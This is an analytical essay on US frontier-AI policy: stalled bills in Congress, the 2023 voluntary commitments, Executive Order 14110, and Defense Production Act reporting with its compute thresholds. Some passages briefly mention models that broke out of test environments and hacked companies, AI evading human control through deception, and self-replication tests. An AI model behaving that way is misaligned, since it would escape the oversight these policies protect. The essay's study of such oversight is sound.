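This was ordinary gridlock, in which many members wanted a law on frontier models but disagreed about how far it should preempt state law. Republicans mostly wanted one national rule for the industry. Cantwell opposed preempting the states with a weak federal standard, and she was not part of the talks between Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz on a new version of the accountability bill. In October she published her own framework on "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

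A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked that same month. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are under existing law. Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

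### Leaders who doubted the risk

There was another obstacle in September 2026 besides the preemption dispute. Johnson said that the tech industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Both had clearly heard the warnings, so disbelief describes their position better than inattention does. Their disbelief also matters more than an ordinary member's would, because a Speaker who thinks the danger is exaggerated can keep a bill off the House floor however much support it has.

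Senate leaders were less dismissive but no more encouraging. Thune, by then the majority leader, said he would see whether his new bill with Klobuchar got "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution that would get a vote and pointed to the tight schedule. Roll Call reported, citing several senators, that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week.

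Some members tried to get around the schedule by asking for unanimous consent. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to do so for a bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch" that they, not the government, would control. He said anything larger was impossible before the midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, though the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and tax services (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

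In these cases, gridlock is hard to separate from disbelief. Many members wanted a law, but some of the people blocking one did not think the problem was serious. Even without the Senate filibuster, a bill would still have had to pass a House whose leader wanted no law.

### The stronger bills of December 2026

The 2026 midterm elections changed the prospects for legislation. Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027, and within a month of the vote, members had published three proposals stronger than any from 2023 or 2024.

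Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described it as a minimum standard that state laws could exceed, and cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan had meanwhile revised FRONTIER.

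Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
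| Main control on release | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | A developer needs approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Sponsors | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties |

MONITOR comes closest to the licensing regime Altman asked for in May 2023. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest, mainly because it covers the speed of development as well as the release of finished models. Its regulator could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of the work, which would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. No bill from 2023 or 2024 came close to giving a regulator these powers.

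The main weakness of SAFE AI is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other rules would take effect only after 18 months. The draft also relies on a single Republican. FRONTIER, which had three Republican sponsors in July, now formally has none. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, and it is unclear why he has not joined the new version. If the reason is that the bill no longer preempts state laws, then removing preemption made it acceptable to safety groups but lost it the votes it needs.

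None of the three bills had passed either chamber by December 5, 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the committees and the floor in the next Congress, but they will need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

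## From voluntary commitments to Executive Order 14110

The White House faced fewer obstacles than Congress in 2023 and moved much faster. In May, Biden's aides began asking the leading AI companies for safety commitments. By the end of October, Biden had ordered the largest developers to report on their models.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led this effort across the government, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. From 2015 to 2020, Reed had worked with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology. This experience may be one reason the White House so often compared AI to social media.

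On April 4, Biden compared AI to social media at a meeting with his outside science advisers. He said social media had already shown the harm that powerful technologies can do without safeguards, especially to young people's mental health, and called on Congress to pass a privacy law (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors*, 2023). When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, Biden said that it remained to be seen but that it could be.

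### What the companies promised

On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Biden joined the meeting and told the executives that they had a fundamental responsibility to ensure their products were safe before release, according to the White House (2023). Officials discussed current and potential risks, which the White House said included risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Officials also asked the companies to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework.

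Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had joined the White House in 2021, became its special adviser on AI that June. He told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the May meeting was about the need for voluntary commitments, which officials and the companies then worked out together. On July 21, seven companies announced eight of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Four of the eight dealt with testing and security:

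- The companies would run red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously, before each major release. They would use outside experts as well as their own staff. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.
- They would work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
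- They would protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. This meant limiting which employees had access and watching for insider threats.
- They would reward outsiders for finding flaws.

The other four commitments covered watermarks on AI-generated images and audio, public reports on each model, research on societal risks, and the use of AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

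The item on self-copying is the clearest reference to losing control of a model. In his six-minute speech that day, Biden talked about threats to democracy, values and jobs, but did not mention self-copying or biological weapons (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

The July commitments had two large gaps. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to ones more powerful than any already released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. The companies also did not say what test result would stop them from releasing a model. In CNAS (2023), Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, raised a related concern, saying there should probably be limits on how widely developers can distribute models that could threaten national security.

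On September 12, eight more companies signed the voluntary commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For them, the White House changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. Otherwise a company behind OpenAI could have kept releasing new models without testing them. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

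### What the government could enforce

The government could enforce very little of the voluntary commitments. No agency was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might cover a false public promise, but most of the commitments were too vague to make an easy case.

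The White House called the voluntary commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises technology companies, expected binding rules to take time and thought the commitments would provide some accountability until then.

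The best evidence on whether the companies kept their promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies from what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

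These scores reflect what companies disclosed as much as what they did. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it catches spies, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the signatories had mostly not promised to publish proof. Some signatories also develop few models, so a promise to protect model weights did not suit them well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, were the companies whose models mattered most for catastrophic risk, and each scored at least 60 percent. Still, nobody outside the companies could tell how much the commitments had changed their behavior.

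Buchanan thought publicity would help enforce the commitments. He pointed out in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published long reports on their testing with each major release, so anyone could hold them to their word. This works for testing because a missing report is obvious, but it works much less well for security, where the public may learn of a failure only after someone has stolen a model.

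### Why Biden chose an executive order

By July 21, Biden had decided to go beyond voluntary promises, and he said that day that he would take executive action in the weeks ahead. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a bridge to government action and confirmed that the administration was developing an executive order.

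*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, gives the fullest account of the drafting. It draws on interviews with Reed and Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff. Biden's Cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and Biden had questioned executives and advocates at several others. On October 26 he went through the order with his aides in the Oval Office. The meeting was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and the election of a new House Speaker.

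The Commerce and Homeland Security departments took the lead on national security recommendations, and Barack Obama helped draft the order, according to ABC News' *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*. Labor and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, pressed the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing.

Officials cited the need for speed as their main reason for acting. Zients recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. An executive order was the obvious way to act quickly, since it needed no votes in Congress.

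They also talked about the risk itself, but mostly in terms of fraud and deception. Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and hearing software imitate a person's voice from a three-second sample. Reed also said that at Camp David Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and had found "plenty more to worry about". Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the film helped inspire the order. The film probably did not matter much, since it came out on July 12, nine days before Biden publicly promised executive action, and Reed said Biden was already worried.

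Reed, Zients and Biden did not say in these accounts that the president was acting because Congress had failed to. Boak and O'Brien noted that Congress was still in the early stages of debating AI, but that was their own observation. The timing also counts against gridlock as the reason, because Schumer had announced his forums only a month before Biden promised executive action and Congress had hardly had time to become deadlocked. The White House also said it was pursuing legislation alongside the order.

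This evidence is limited because the White House had good reason to be polite about Congress. Schumer was in the audience when Biden signed the order, and Biden praised him by name. Biden needed Schumer and his Republican partners to get a law later. Officials had also watched the privacy bill fail the year before, and may have privately expected AI legislation to fail too.

"We still need Congress to act," Biden said at the signing, according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). But the laws he went on to describe would have limited the personal data that technology companies collect and banned advertising targeted at children. He had asked for much the same in April and July. He did not ask for a specific law on frontier models in any of the three speeches. Even if gridlock was stopping a law that the White House badly wanted, Biden could still have said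 what should be in it.

The day after signing the order in October, Biden met the four senators who ran the forums. Buchanan, who attended, found the meeting collaborative. Axios (2023) reported that the order was "turbocharging" work on legislation. Schumer had already said in July that a law was needed to build on the voluntary commitments (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden Securing Safety Commitments*).

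By June 2024 Buchanan was describing something closer to gridlock. He said few bills had passed because Congress had been busy with aid to Ukraine, the choice of a Speaker and government funding, and because it was now an election year. He added that the White House was using its executive powers to the fullest and would need Congress at some point. His account is decent evidence of why no law followed the order, but weaker evidence of why Biden chose to issue one.

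### Eight principles, one of them about safety

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register. In it, Biden set out eight principles, each with its own section of instructions to agencies.

| Principle | Section | Example of what Biden ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 4 | Reports from developers of the largest models |
| Innovation and competition | 5 | Easier immigration for AI experts |
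| Support for workers | 6 | A study of AI's effects on the labor market |
| Equity and civil rights | 7 | Guidance to prevent bias in tools that landlords use |
| Protection of consumers and patients | 8 | A safety program for AI in health care |
| Privacy | 9 | Research on technology that protects personal data |
| The government's own use of AI | 10 | A chief AI officer at each major agency |
| Leadership abroad | 11 | Work with allies on a common approach |

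Nearly everything on catastrophic risk is in section 4 of the order. In that section, Biden directed NIST to write guidelines for red-team tests, the Energy Department to develop ways of testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, and the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI could help people make weapons of these kinds. Section 4.2 contains the reporting duties.

One of the more practical measures concerned synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. Biden told agencies that fund biology research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen customers' orders. He did not need a new law because the government can attach conditions to its grants, but the rule did not cover laboratories that use only private money.

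Even section 4 was partly about other things, such as watermarks. But the amount of space a subject gets in an order is a poor guide to how worried the drafters were about it. Biden could give agencies many instructions on housing, hiring and health care because they already had legal powers there, whereas they had almost no powers over frontier models.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

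The order called a dangerous general-purpose model a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning without people labeling the examples. It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It also had to be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it was.

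The definition gives three examples of such a risk. A model could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

This last clause matters a lot for understanding what officials believed. In 2020 the Trump budget office left general AI out of its guidance as too theoretical. Three years later, a president listed a model's escape from human control alongside nuclear weapons in a document with the force of law. Neither the Blumenthal–Hawley framework nor Romney's later bill went that far. The clause could cover a model that deceives people on its own initiative or one that helps a person avoid oversight, but either reading treats the danger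 as real enough to define.

The definition covered models even if they had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. This makes sense because users often find ways around safeguards. The definition would not have covered a model that could only design proteins, however dangerous it was, because it would not be useful across a wide range of contexts.

The definition was also hard to apply in advance, because a developer can find out whether a model is good at helping to make weapons only by testing it after it has been built. For the reporting duties, Biden therefore used the amount of training compute as a temporary substitute.

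### What the order could not do

The order required developers to tell the government about their models and share their test results, and Hagy and Jones reported that the government could sue a company that refused. But a company with alarming results could report them and release the model anyway. Biden therefore overstated the order's effect when he said at the signing that he would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before allowing anyone to use them. Buchanan described the order more accurately when he said it "doesn't limit what they can develop".

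Buchanan acknowledged that without a new statute, the White House could not force companies to tell the public what data they had trained their models on, or to watermark what those models produced. It also lacked the authority to require AI systems to be more secure, although weak security could let a foreign government steal a frontier model. He said it was ultimately up to Congress to decide what the government could compel.

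Biden's power was limited even within the government. The order's definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, so he could only encourage them to act. He also lacked the power to license frontier models.

### What the agencies did, and the AI Safety Institute

Biden gave the agencies between 90 days and a year for most tasks, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security. In January 2024, Reed convened the officials in charge, and the agencies reported finishing everything due in the first 90 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). In June, Buchanan said the agencies had met every deadline so far. About 30 agencies had appointed chief AI officers, and the government had hired hundreds of people with technical skills.

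These are the administration's own figures, and many of the tasks were to write a report or issue guidance. Still, this was a good record for an order with so many deadlines. It shows that federal agencies could do a lot of work on AI quickly when a president told them to, so it is harder to blame earlier inaction on a slow bureaucracy.

The most important new body for catastrophic risk was the AI Safety Institute, which Harris announced in London on November 1, 2023. The order does not name the institute, but Buchanan said it came out of the order, because someone had to work out how to tell whether a model was safe. The Commerce Department placed the institute within NIST. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide who had helped develop the order.

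The institute's job was to study AI safety and write guidance, including on how to check that a model does not make biological weapons easier to build. The Commerce Department planned to base its questions to developers on that guidance, which would give the institute some influence over the reporting requirements. The institute could not force companies to hand over models, but companies had promised early access, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting it test models before and after release.

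In the same London speech, Harris gave the clearest statement of the White House's view of catastrophic AI risk. She said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence. She did not want these threats to crowd out everything else, and argued that harms people already suffered, such as losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, were existential for them too.

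Harris and Buchanan both stressed that the administration had worked on AI before ChatGPT, but their example was the Blueprint. At the signing, Harris said the Blueprint addressed the threats of algorithmic discrimination, privacy violations and deepfakes. This is further evidence that the administration paid little attention to catastrophic risk before 2023.

### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. It had lasted less than 15 months. Republicans had promised to repeal it in their July 2024 platform, saying it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. On January 23, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and undo whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

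The complaint's reference to left-wing ideas was presumably aimed at the sections on equity and civil rights. By putting these in the same order as the rules on biological weapons, Biden made it easy for his successor to remove both at once. Two separate orders might have given the safety rules a slightly better chance of surviving, although many Republicans disliked the reporting duties too.

A law would have been much harder to undo than Biden's order, because the filibuster and other obstacles that made an order attractive in 2023 would also have made a law hard to repeal in 2025.

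Wang and colleagues note that Trump did not undo the voluntary commitments. The AI Safety Institute also survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the center kept testing models for security risks. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the White House was considering having the center review new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) linked this change to models that were very good at finding security flaws.

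### Too much or too little

People who thought the order went too far objected mainly to the government's interest in computing power. The libertarian magazine Reason collected some of their reactions. Paul Graham, a prominent startup investor, warned that the government was on its way to regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate. He presumably meant that as chips get cheaper, many people may be able to afford the computing power that only a giant company can afford today. Jeff Amico complained that the order treated computing, a neutral technology, as a dangerous resource. Another critic feared "death by a thousand cuts" as many agencies each added their own rules.

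Graham's criticism was fair for any fixed threshold, but Biden had told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. Amico's objection is weaker. Even if computing power is neutral, it is one of the few things about a future model that anyone can measure before training ends, and in 2023 only a few companies used enough of it to matter. The worry about many small rules was more reasonable, given how many agencies the order instructed, but it applied mostly to the sections on housing, health and jobs and hardly at all to the reporting duties.

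Others thought Biden had done too little, and Bengio had already pointed out that the order imposed no controls. After Biden left office, Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* put a similar criticism to Buchanan in an interview, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan believed that an extraordinarily powerful technology was only a few years away. Yet by Klein's account, the White House had done very little to restrain it, asking companies only to share safety data.

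Buchanan replied that officials should understand what they are doing before they act. He thought they could consistently expect transformative AI soon and still not have a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. He said the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office, and had created the AI Safety Institute so that the next team would be ready.

One reader who discussed the interview on an online forum was not persuaded. The reader argued that if officials had really grasped what the companies said they were building, they would have taken drastic action at once, such as banning it or nationalizing the companies. To this reader, the officials' calm showed that they did not appreciate how serious the situation was.

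This conclusion is too strong. Someone who expects a danger in several years but does not yet know which rules would reduce it can sensibly start by learning how to measure it. Biden also had no legal power to ban frontier models. But Buchanan's plan depended on the next president continuing the work, and by July 2024 the Republican Party had promised in writing to repeal the order.

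## Reporting under the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 was the part of Executive Order 14110 that put binding duties on the developers of frontier models. Biden based most of the section on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. The main legal dispute over the order was whether a president could use that law to make AI companies report on their safety tests.

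### What the act lets a president do

Three of the act's original seven titles are still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other work. Title III lets the president offer loans, purchase commitments and grants to expand production. Title VII contains various other powers, including those to block some corporate transactions and to demand information from businesses.

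Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports and inspect the records and property of "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the act. Congress also specifically allowed him to demand information for studies of how well American industry could support the national defense. The president does not have to declare an emergency first.

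A person who willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model, and far smaller than the $1 million a day in the Obernolte–Trahan draft of 2026. The threat of prosecution, or of a court order to comply, is more serious. The government must also keep most of what it collects confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

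In an ordinary section 705 survey, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends companies a long questionnaire about subjects such as their suppliers, customers and capacity. The Pentagon often wants this information to find weak points in its supply chain. In November 2026, for example, the two departments announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was limiting the use of 3D printing in defense production, according to a Pentagon release listed by Newsroom America.

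### Who had to report, and what

Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the reporting duties, but did not itself require any company to do anything. The full text is in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The first duty was for companies developing a potential dual-use foundation model. It also covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, although Biden did not define what would count as showing intent. These companies had to report to the federal government, through Commerce, on an ongoing basis. They had to cover three subjects:

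- **Training.** Companies had to describe any current or planned work on training such a model, and how they were protecting the training process against sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights.** They had to say who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- **Red-team tests.** They had to give the results of tests based on guidance that NIST was to write, and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

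NIST had 270 days to write its guidance, so Biden required companies in the meantime to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. They also had to report the results of any tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, use software tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

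During this interim period, the order required companies to share the results of any tests they had run, but did not require them to run tests. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had nothing to report on the subject. The largest developers had already promised the White House that they would test for these dangers, so the gap mattered more for companies that had made no such promise.

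Any individual or organization, including universities, that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report it. A cluster is a group of linked machines that can work on the same training run. The report had to give the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not what it was used for.

The two duties complemented each other. The reports on models depended on companies being honest about their plans, but a cluster is a physical object that uses a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. If a company reported an enormous cluster but no models, Commerce would know to ask what the cluster was for.

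### The thresholds

Biden told Commerce to define which models and clusters the duties covered, and to update the definition regularly. Until it did so, interim thresholds applied:

| What someone had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | More than 10^26 operations of training compute |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations |
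| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with machines in a single data center and network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Biden set the biological threshold 1,000 times lower because a model trained on DNA or proteins can be very capable in its narrow field with far less computing power. The lower threshold partly made up for the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which left out such narrow models. The fix was slightly awkward because the threshold applied to "any model", but the duty to report applied to developers of dual-use foundation models.

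Another problem was that the threshold applied to any model that "was trained" with enough computing power. Read literally, this would let a developer wait until training was over to report. That can't have been the intention, because the same section required reports on planned training. A company would therefore have had to estimate its training compute in advance.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company owns a cluster exactly at the threshold and wants to train a model that is also exactly at the threshold. The time it needs is the total number of operations divided by the number the cluster performs each second:

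10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40 percent utilization, which is typical for a large training run, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The same run then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The two thresholds therefore complement each other. Anyone with a reportable cluster could train a reportable model in about a month, so a report on the cluster could give the government some warning. A company with a cluster a tenth of that size would need about 290 days, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

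In 2023 the standard chip for training frontier models was Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly used. A cluster at the threshold would have needed about 100,000 of these chips, which would have cost billions of dollars. At 8-bit precision the chip is about twice as fast, so 50,000 would have been enough. Biden did not specify a precision, so a company with 60,000 chips could have argued that its cluster was above or below the threshold.

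The biological threshold was much easier to reach. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization performs 10^23 operations in about three days, and a startup or a well-funded research institute could afford that much computing.

### Which models crossed the line

None of the best-known models of 2023 reached 10^26 operations. Most leading developers kept their training compute secret, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced that December. The threshold was evidently meant for the next generation of models. The cluster in the example above could have trained GPT-4 in about six days.

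The biological threshold was the first that a well-known American model exceeded. In June 2024 the startup EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model for designing proteins. The company had trained the largest version with about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold.

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first released general-purpose model that Epoch AI estimated to be clearly above 10^26. It came out in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. The general threshold probably still mattered while the order lasted, because xAI did much of the training in 2024, when companies had to report planned and current training. OpenAI was probably in the same position with GPT-4.5, which it released ten days after Grok 3.

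Training compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched leading American models on many tests after a training run of only about 3 × 10^24 operations. A fixed reporting threshold would have missed a similar American model.

### Foreign customers of cloud companies

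Section 4.2 also set out duties for cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that rent computing power to customers abroad. In a letter to Speaker Johnson, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden based these duties on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than the DPA. Under this law, a president who declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad gains broad control over foreign transactions. In April 2015, Obama had declared such an emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and it was still in force.

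Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The interim threshold was harder to meet than the one for American developers, because training had to use more than 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster that met the conditions above. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would also have had to report such customers, and separate rules would have required them to verify their customers' identities, including names, addresses and means of payment.

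Unlike developers, who reported on themselves, cloud companies were to report on their customers. These rules were mainly meant to stop foreign hackers, and Trump had signed an earlier order on foreign cloud customers on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. The cloud rules also had a stronger legal basis than the developer reporting requirement, since they applied to foreign transactions under a declared emergency. Commerce proposed them in January 2024 but had not finalized them when Trump returned to office.

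### What Commerce did with the power

Commerce sent its first demands to AI developers in January 2024. On January 29 the White House announced that the department had used the DPA to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information, especially about their safety tests. Commerce later described these demands as a pilot survey.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have added the reporting duty to its existing regulations on industry surveys. That placement fits the administration's argument that it was using an old power in a normal way. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies at first and gave the public a month to comment.

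BIS kept the general threshold but changed other parts of the interim terms:

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations per second, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links of over 300 gigabits per second |
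| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, covering current activities and plans for the next six months |

After a company notified BIS that it had crossed a threshold or planned to, the bureau would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. This clearly improved on the order's vague wording, because developers would know when to report and BIS would usually hear about a training run before it started.

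Dropping the biological threshold was a step backward, at least for catastrophic risk. A model for designing proteins could be among the more dangerous kinds of AI if misused, and BIS proposed the change three months after ESM3 crossed the old threshold. BIS may have wanted to deal with such models separately, or to avoid burdening academic researchers.

BIS had not finalized the rule by January 20, 2025, when Trump revoked the order and ended Biden's instruction to Commerce. A final rule would have kept companies' reporting duty in place until Commerce formally withdrew the rule. The department took more than ten months to propose it, and that delay made the policy easier to undo, although the Trump administration would probably have withdrawn a final rule as well.

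The companies' answers have remained secret. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank about their security, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the reports' value. It is unclear whether a company ever reported an alarming test result, or whether an official acted on one. The reporting requirement lasted about a year, so Commerce received at most a few rounds of answers.

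### Was it legal?

The administration argued that AI posed a threat to national security that justified using the act, according to the opening of a January 26, 2024 Politico article carried in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*. Supporters of this use had a simple argument from the act's text, in which Congress gave the president wide discretion to demand information from "any person", and Commerce had been surveying industries under section 705 for decades. *The White House Chapter*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, included the DPA among existing powers the White House could use on AI.

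Critics said that Biden had turned a law about wartime production into a law about regulating software. An opinion piece in The Hill, *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, called this an abuse of a law meant to prevent shortages. Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, made a more detailed case in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). She conceded that Biden had "plausibly" derived the duties from section 705 and that its broad language seemed to give him a lot of discretion. But she argued that he could use that discretion only for the act's purposes, which she took to be ensuring the supply of goods and services critical to national defense.

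Mehra's argument depends on how the Defense Production Act defines "national defense". The definition includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has widened it several times, adding energy in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the September 11 attacks. She thought AI did not fit the definition, because the act had always dealt with tangible needs and AI was not in short supply.

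The order seems to have been written with this in mind. It says the reports are meant to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for uses including national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure, which presents them as a matter of supply. It also defines a dual-use foundation model by its risk to security, "national economic security" and "national public health or safety", nearly the same words the DPA uses to explain what makes infrastructure critical. This wording would have given the government's lawyers some basis for defending the order, though it doesn't prove that the order was lawful.

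Mehra also claimed that the duties rested on vague concerns about bias, ethics and transparency, but this is much weaker than her argument about supply. The passages she quoted come from the order's opening sections on its general purpose and principles. Section 4.2 covers security, weapons, hacking and self-replication, and does not mention bias or jobs. Discrimination could have entered only indirectly, through NIST's guidance, which could have included tests for discriminatory outputs because the order's definition of red-teaming covers them.

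Some of the reporting duties are easier to defend than others. Reports on computing clusters and training plans closely resemble an ordinary survey, since the Pentagon needs to know what American AI companies can build. Questions about the security of model weights are also easy to justify, because a foreign government that stole the weights would gain a military advantage. The test results on biological weapons and self-replication are harder to justify under section 705, which is about what industry can do for national defense, because they mostly concern a product's risks to the public. A court might have upheld the first two requirements and struck down the third, unless it accepted that homeland security covered all of them.

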